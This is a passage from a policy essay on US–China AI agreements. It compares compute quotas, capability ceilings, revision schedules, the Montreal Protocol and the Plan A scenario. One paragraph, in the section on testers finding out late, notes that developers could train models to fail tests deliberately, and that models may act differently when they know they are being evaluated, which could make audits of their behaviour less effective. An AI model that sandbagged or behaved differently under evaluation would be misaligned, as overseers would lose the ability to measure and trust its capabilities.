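A model's score doesn't correspond to any particular task. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. Negotiators would therefore have to guess at a limit, much as MIRI did with its FLOP limits.

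Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. If the floor is 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 closed about a fifth of the remaining distance, but an equal step from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of it. If the floor is 0.50, the second step would close less than a third. Parties that relaxed a limit by the same amount each time could unknowingly permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

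### Testers find out late

The main argument against capability limits is that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain it. This argument led MIRI to use FLOP instead.

Developers can measure log-perplexity during pre-training, and since it falls gradually, they could stop a run before it reached a set limit. They can't do the same for the abilities that emerge afterward, when they adapt the model and teach it to reason.

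Heim and Koessler cite estimates that those later gains are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. With k at its central value of 0.168, that is 0.27 to 0.50 points on the scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, or 11 to 20 months of progress at the recent rate. A model could pass its test and later exceed the ceiling because somebody found a better way to use it. If its parameters were already public, no agency could take them back.

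Tests also become less useful as models improve. Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period by the time of GPT-4. Epoch AI designed the ECI to handle this by combining older and newer benchmarks into one scale, but people must keep writing harder tests, and a limit set on that scale would depend on how well each new test was linked to the old ones.

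Under a capability limit, developers would also have a reason to do badly on tests. Keeping the questions secret does much less to prevent deliberately low scores than inflated ones, because a developer can train a model to refuse or fail whole categories of tasks. Models may also behave differently when tested. Pachocki expects them to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, and current methods of auditing their behavior to become less effective. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and doubts that making this compulsory would give the tests any force.

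Compute is easier to limit than capability because inspectors can check the chips without knowing anything about the model. *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list of policy arguments, calls training compute an imperfect but robust proxy for capability and lists its simplicity as an advantage.

### One ceiling for every state

A capability ceiling would replace a compute threshold, not a compute quota, because the parties can't divide a capability score among themselves. They can divide 4 x 10^25 FLOP into four shares, and a state that uses its share doesn't reduce the others'. If the ceiling is a score of 175 and one state builds a model that reaches it, the other three can still do the same, and no state can sell unused points.

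A common ceiling would also hold back the leading country first. If Chinese companies stayed about seven months behind, as they have on average since 2023, and kept progressing at the same rate, they would reach the ceiling about seven months after the Americans, ending the American lead. The parties could set a lower ceiling for China, but China would have little reason to sign a treaty that required it to stay behind. The frontier rises about 14 ECI points a year, so the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would require a Chinese ceiling 14 to 28 points below the American one.

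Equal ceilings on capability would not limit how many copies of a model each state could run. If two states both had models at 175, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies and get far more work out of them. Parties that cared about the balance of power would therefore still want to divide compute. That quota would also become outdated, though more slowly. Excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, the cost of running a model at a given level of capability has been falling about 3x a year, so a fixed quota would permit about three times as many copies each year.

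Inspectors would also still have to count chips under a capability ceiling. A state could submit one model for testing and keep a stronger one on a few servers. To be confident they had seen every important model, inspectors would need to know about every large training run. They would therefore have to monitor the same data centers as under a compute limit, and also get access to the models.

### Compute limits reset by measured capability

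The parties could instead still limit compute but use capability scores to set the limit. The AI Futures Project has proposed something like this for American companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four options, which they developed in about a week and call tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers. As safeguards improve, the government could instead set minimum shares, such as 70% of a company's compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from using it to make models more capable.

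The government would then measure the capability of frontier models with a single metric such as the ECI, preferably with some private benchmarks, and adjust the minimum shares. If capability rose too fast, the government could require companies to spend more on customers and safety.

Another option is to cap the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research, perhaps by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option is to limit risk itself, for example to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this option ideal if officials carry it out well, but warn that such subjective judgments are more vulnerable to incompetent or ill-intentioned governments.

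Quotas between states could work the same way. They would still be set in compute, which states can divide and inspectors can check, and the capability score would change only the total. Every state's quota would shrink by the same proportion, so a new measurement would not by itself reopen the argument over who gets how much.

This would also make errors in converting capability to compute less serious. Suppose the parties want to keep the best model that anyone can train within the quotas at the same level of capability. They believe this takes a sixfold cut each year, but it actually takes the twentyfold cut that the Llama 3.1 models imply. The table compares a fixed schedule of sixfold cuts with one that also corrects for any excess capability reviewers measured that year. Capability is on the same scale as before, where methods add about 0.3 points a year.

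| Year | Excess with fixed sixfold cuts | Excess with yearly correction | Next cut under yearly correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 12x |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 16x |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 18x |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 19x |

With fixed cuts, the excess grows every year and reaches two years' worth of progress by the fifth year. With corrections, it levels off at about eight months' worth. The cuts approach the right size even though the reviewers never learn the true value of k, because they only have to see that models are still too capable and cut further. Within a few years, however, twentyfold cuts would push the quotas below what inspectors can detect.

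Corrections can work only if reviewers measure the best models the quotas permit, including unreleased ones. A company needs high scores to sell a model, which limits how far it can understate its products' ability, but it has no such reason to be open about models it keeps for its own research. Reviewers also could not score a model until it existed, so parties that feared a sudden jump in capability would still need a safety margin.

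## How can a quota be predictable for years and still keep up?

A government that builds a large data center wants to know how much of the center's capacity the quota will let it use when the center opens two or three years later. But the parties have to change the quota at least once a year to keep the permitted capability about the same.

### The case for long terms

A state that knew its allocation for five years could build to match it and borrow against it. Fewer reviews would also mean fewer chances to quarrel, since each one gives every government an occasion to leave, tie the quota to a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, or demand a bigger share. If each review carried a 5% risk of ending the agreement (a figure invented for illustration), an agreement with reviews every six months would have a 36% chance of surviving ten years, compared with 60% for yearly reviews and 86% for reviews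 every three years.

Two rivals that have agreed on shares also have good reason to leave them alone. If a party's next share depends on how many chips it owns when talks begin, it will buy more chips beforehand. New talks would also have no natural division to fall back on. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a blogger's review of a proposed cap on robots and compute, notes that a limit per person would shrink China's lead over the United States, and that the United States would object to caps that copy what each country already has. For compute alone, the United States would probably prefer caps based on current holdings, because American companies own far more chips, and China would probably prefer a limit per person, because it has about four times as many people.

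### The case for short terms

A quota fixed for five years gives the parties certainty about hardware but not about the capability they wanted to limit, because training methods improve. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that any compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. Short quota terms also stop errors from compounding.

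Regular reviews may also make an agreement easier to sign. A government that can't guess who will lead in AI in 2031 might accept a share for one year that it would refuse for five, and a government that thinks its share unfair can wait for the next review instead of withdrawing. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI arms control should start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

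### Five schedules compared

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a usage quota of 10^27 FLOP a year, about what 32,000 H100s can perform at half speed. They want the quota to keep allowing what it allowed on the first day. Training efficiency improves 3x a year for two years, as expected, and then unexpectedly improves 6x a year for three years. A has enough chips to use its whole quota, and B has enough to use half. A review during the term takes four months to produce a binding change.

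| Schedule | Highest drift | Notice before a change | Changes in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for five years | 1,944x, at the end | No changes | 0 |
| Full renegotiation every six months | 3.1x | Four months | 9 |
| Cut to a third every year, announced at the start | 24x, at the end | One to four years | 4 |
| Rolling: next year firm, later years provisional | 12x, at the end of the fourth year | One year | 4 |
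| Review whenever the quota has doubled in worth | 3.6x | Four months, on a date nobody can predict | 6 |

Every schedule in the table has the same problem. By the end of the fifth year, a quota that kept up perfectly would have shrunk to about 5 x 10^23 FLOP, and the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored can perform that much in a year.

Under a fixed-term quota, a state can train more capable models without cheating by delaying its largest training runs until the last year, when each operation achieves the most. When the term expired, the parties would have to cut their quotas by 99.95% at once to return to the starting level of capability. Whichever state was doing best would prefer a nominally temporary extension of the old quota while talks continued.

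*Full renegotiation* keeps drift low, but it gives each side nine chances to reopen its share. B would ask for more whenever it opened a new site. A could drag out the talks, because the old quota would keep loosening until they ended.

Investors would like pre-announced yearly cuts best. The cuts match progress exactly until its pace changes, and then the error doubles every year. A state whose companies had found much better training methods would keep quiet about them, since the other side might ask for steeper cuts if it knew.

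Under a rolling allocation, the parties confirm the next year's quota at the start of each year and publish provisional figures for the years after. When progress speeds up in the third year, the fourth year's quota is already firm, so the excess builds to 12x before the fifth year's corrected figure takes effect. A state could gain a year by hiding its progress until the confirmation date has passed. It could also build to the provisional figures and then object that a lower quota would waste its investment. The parties could weaken that objection by stating in advance that provisional figures carry no right to compensation.

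Under a triggered review, the parties meet only when reviewers find that a fixed capability takes half the compute it did when the quota last changed. This saves effort if progress is slow. The 3.6x drift in the table is correct only if reviewers notice the halving on the day it happens. If their evidence arrived 16 weeks late, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report did, drift would reach 6.3x.

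Both states could manipulate the trigger. A could keep its best models secret so that the trigger never fired. B might want it to fire, because the first cut would reduce each quota to about 35% of its original size. A would lose 65% of the computing it does, while B, which uses only half its quota, would lose about 31%. B could lawfully set off the trigger by publishing an efficient training method.

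A trigger can act on a forecast instead of waiting for the event itself. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes an example. If production of consumer hardware seemed on track to roughly double, governments might limit it with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or do both. A forecast gives more notice than a measurement, but the parties have to agree on it.

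### Separate clocks

A quota has several parts that go out of date at different speeds, though the schedules above treat it as one number. In the example, each state's share is half of a total of 2 x 10^27 FLOP a year. If the parties count chips, they also need a table for converting one type of chip into another. Better training methods make the total obsolete within months, and new chips make the table obsolete every year or so. Shares reflect the balance of power and bargaining, which usually change more slowly.

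A and B could fix their shares for five years and review only the total every six months. Drift would peak at 3.1x, the same as under full renegotiation, but they would have only one number to negotiate. Emergency powers, such as the draft treaty's thirty-day changes, would cover sudden inventions between reviews.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) proposes that a regulator cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs in each period and require developers to hold permits for what they use. A risk multiplier, informed by independent evaluations, would raise or lower the number of permits needed per unit of compute. With a multiplier of 1.5, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use up 1.5 x 10^25 of the cap. The multiplier could change with each evaluation while the cap stayed fixed until the next period. The weakness is that the multiplier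 brings back subjective judgments, although the article recommends compute because inspectors can measure it without them.

The parties also have to decide what happens when they can't agree on a new total. If the old total stays in force, as in the draft treaty, a state that prefers it can keep it by blocking a revision. The treaty could instead schedule a yearly cut that applies unless both states agree on another figure, so a state that blocked a revision would get the scheduled cut. World Trade Organization members similarly adopt a panel's report on a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it.

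Even a proportional cut isn't neutral, as A and B found with the trigger, so states would still argue about shares. Separate revision schedules make those arguments less frequent but probably angrier.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with separate revision schedules is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each chemical is weighted by its ozone-depleting potential relative to CFC-11, a refrigerant. A country multiplies the tons it produces or consumes by these weights and adds up the results within each group of chemicals, much as an inspector would convert chips to H100-equivalents. Each limit is a percentage of the country's own level in a past year (1986 for the first CFCs), so tightening a limit doesn't change countries' shares.

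The parties can change the limits and the weights by a procedure called adjustment. Panels of experts assess the science and the available technology at least every four years. Any proposed adjustment must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties try for consensus, and if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. It takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary formally notifies the parties, unless they choose another date.

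Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In Beijing in 1999, the parties agreed on both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment took effect for all of them in 2000, but the last party did not ratify the amendment until 2014.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have made seven adjustments, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, all by consensus. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. The first adjustment changed that to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the second moved the date up to 1996. The 2007 adjustment brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, by about ten years.

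They have done much less to update the weights. The treaty still counts a ton of halon-1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, as ten tons of CFC-11, although later scientific assessments put the figure above 15. The outdated weight did little harm because the limits were heading toward zero, where weights stop mattering. A compute quota would need its conversion factors for as long as it lasted. So although the ozone treaty is good evidence that states will tighten an agreed total, it is weak evidence that they will keep a conversion table current.

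The procedure would also be slow for compute. A proposed change takes at least a year to become binding. Ozone negotiators could wait that long because the damage builds up over decades.

Consent was also easier for other reasons. A few companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them and sell substitutes. No country's military position depended on refrigerants. Richer countries paid developing countries' costs through a special fund, and members restricted trade with states that stayed out. A thinner ozone layer harmed every country, and producing more CFCs than a rival gave no lasting advantage.

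The ozone treaty's voting rule would not carry over either. The treaty has nearly 200 parties, so no single state can block an adjustment. In an agreement between only the United States and China, a two-thirds majority would require both countries, which would give each a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change, which is true when those parties agree. The ozone treaty is flexible because no party has a veto, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that for its AI program.

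### Plan A: letting compute grow

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed description of a long AI agreement. In its scenario, the United States and China sign a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published the scenario in July as a recommendation, called Plan A, not a forecast. Under the deal, inspectors monitor nearly all AI chips, companies publish their training methods, and governments decide which methods are too dangerous to use, but there is no shrinking compute quota.

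Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes Plan A's supplement on compute, in which the world's stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then 1.3x to 2x a year until 2040, for a total of about 10,000x over the decade. A separate cap limits growth in the production of robots and compute to 4x a year. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, around 4,500 times what Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

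The capability limit is the one that changes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that both countries would raise a common ceiling together at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives reasons for letting capability grow through compute rather than better methods. Governments can physically guard chips, but methods leak to secret projects. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read.

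Forethought objects that all this compute becomes dangerous if the deal fails. *Plan A by AI 2040* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, after compute had grown 100x, the explosion would be 25 times as fast. In 2040 it would be around 600 times as fast, so a year-long process could take less than a day. But *Plan A* doubts that speed is the main cause of risk, since researchers would also know much more about aligning AI by then.

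Forethought would instead start by holding compute fixed and allowing slow progress in methods, because the parties can add data centers later but would find it very hard to remove them. The same asymmetry applies to a rolling quota. If the parties set low quotas for the provisional years, they can raise them later without stranding anyone's investment.

#### How long would it last?

Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two partly because agreements fall apart. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports that the plan's supplement on the decline of the deal gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years, or almost 7% a year if the risk is constant.

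In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan puts the chance of a secret project reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%. By these estimates, which are guesses by the plan's supporters, the agreement is much more likely to fail because a government stops wanting it than because someone successfully cheats.

Plan A offers little on how governments would settle disagreements before that point. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that agreements normally exist to narrow what the parties can fight about, and that no state would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would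 resolve a dispute. Its writer suspects the gap is deliberate, because any procedure that suits Washington will tend not to suit Beijing. One of the plan's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency plus case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. That may be true for banning a particular method, but case-by-case bargaining would work badly for a quota that has to change every few months.

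### When the balance of power shifts

Friedman's broader objection applies to any quota. Inspectors can check whether a state is keeping its obligations, but they can't give it a reason to go on accepting them as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving its companies access to published methods and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks Washington would refuse those concessions. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

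*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* accepts that there may be no terms both sides would agree to today, but argues that many peace treaties looked impossible until the day the parties signed. That explains how a deal could begin, but not why a side that came to regret the terms would stay.

Plan A would settle in advance the balance of compute that the two sides would return to if the deal collapsed. Most American data centers would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and most Chinese ones in Canada. After a collapse, each side's compute would be destroyed, by its owner or its rival, except for a reserve that matched the balance before the agreement. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but the reserves would be split 80% to 8%.

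In principle this reassures the United States, which can let China's share grow because a breakdown would restore the American lead. But it also gives American leaders something to gain from a breakdown, since their compute advantage would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. The economic losses would be enormous, and Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the destruction. Friedman adds that data centers within a rival's reach could invite a first strike during a false alarm.

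A quota with slow-moving shares is especially exposed to Friedman's objection, since the shares reflect the balance of power on the day of signing. If China's chip industry grew fast enough to fill a much larger quota by the third year of a five-year term, Beijing would have two more years under a division it had reason to resent. Withdrawal periods help a little, because a state that must give four months' notice has time to change its mind, and its rivals have time to make it a better offer. The parties could also agree on limited corrections to shares during the term, for example by letting one state buy the other's unused quota. In the example, B could sell the half it doesn't use, which would give A a reason to want B in the agreement.
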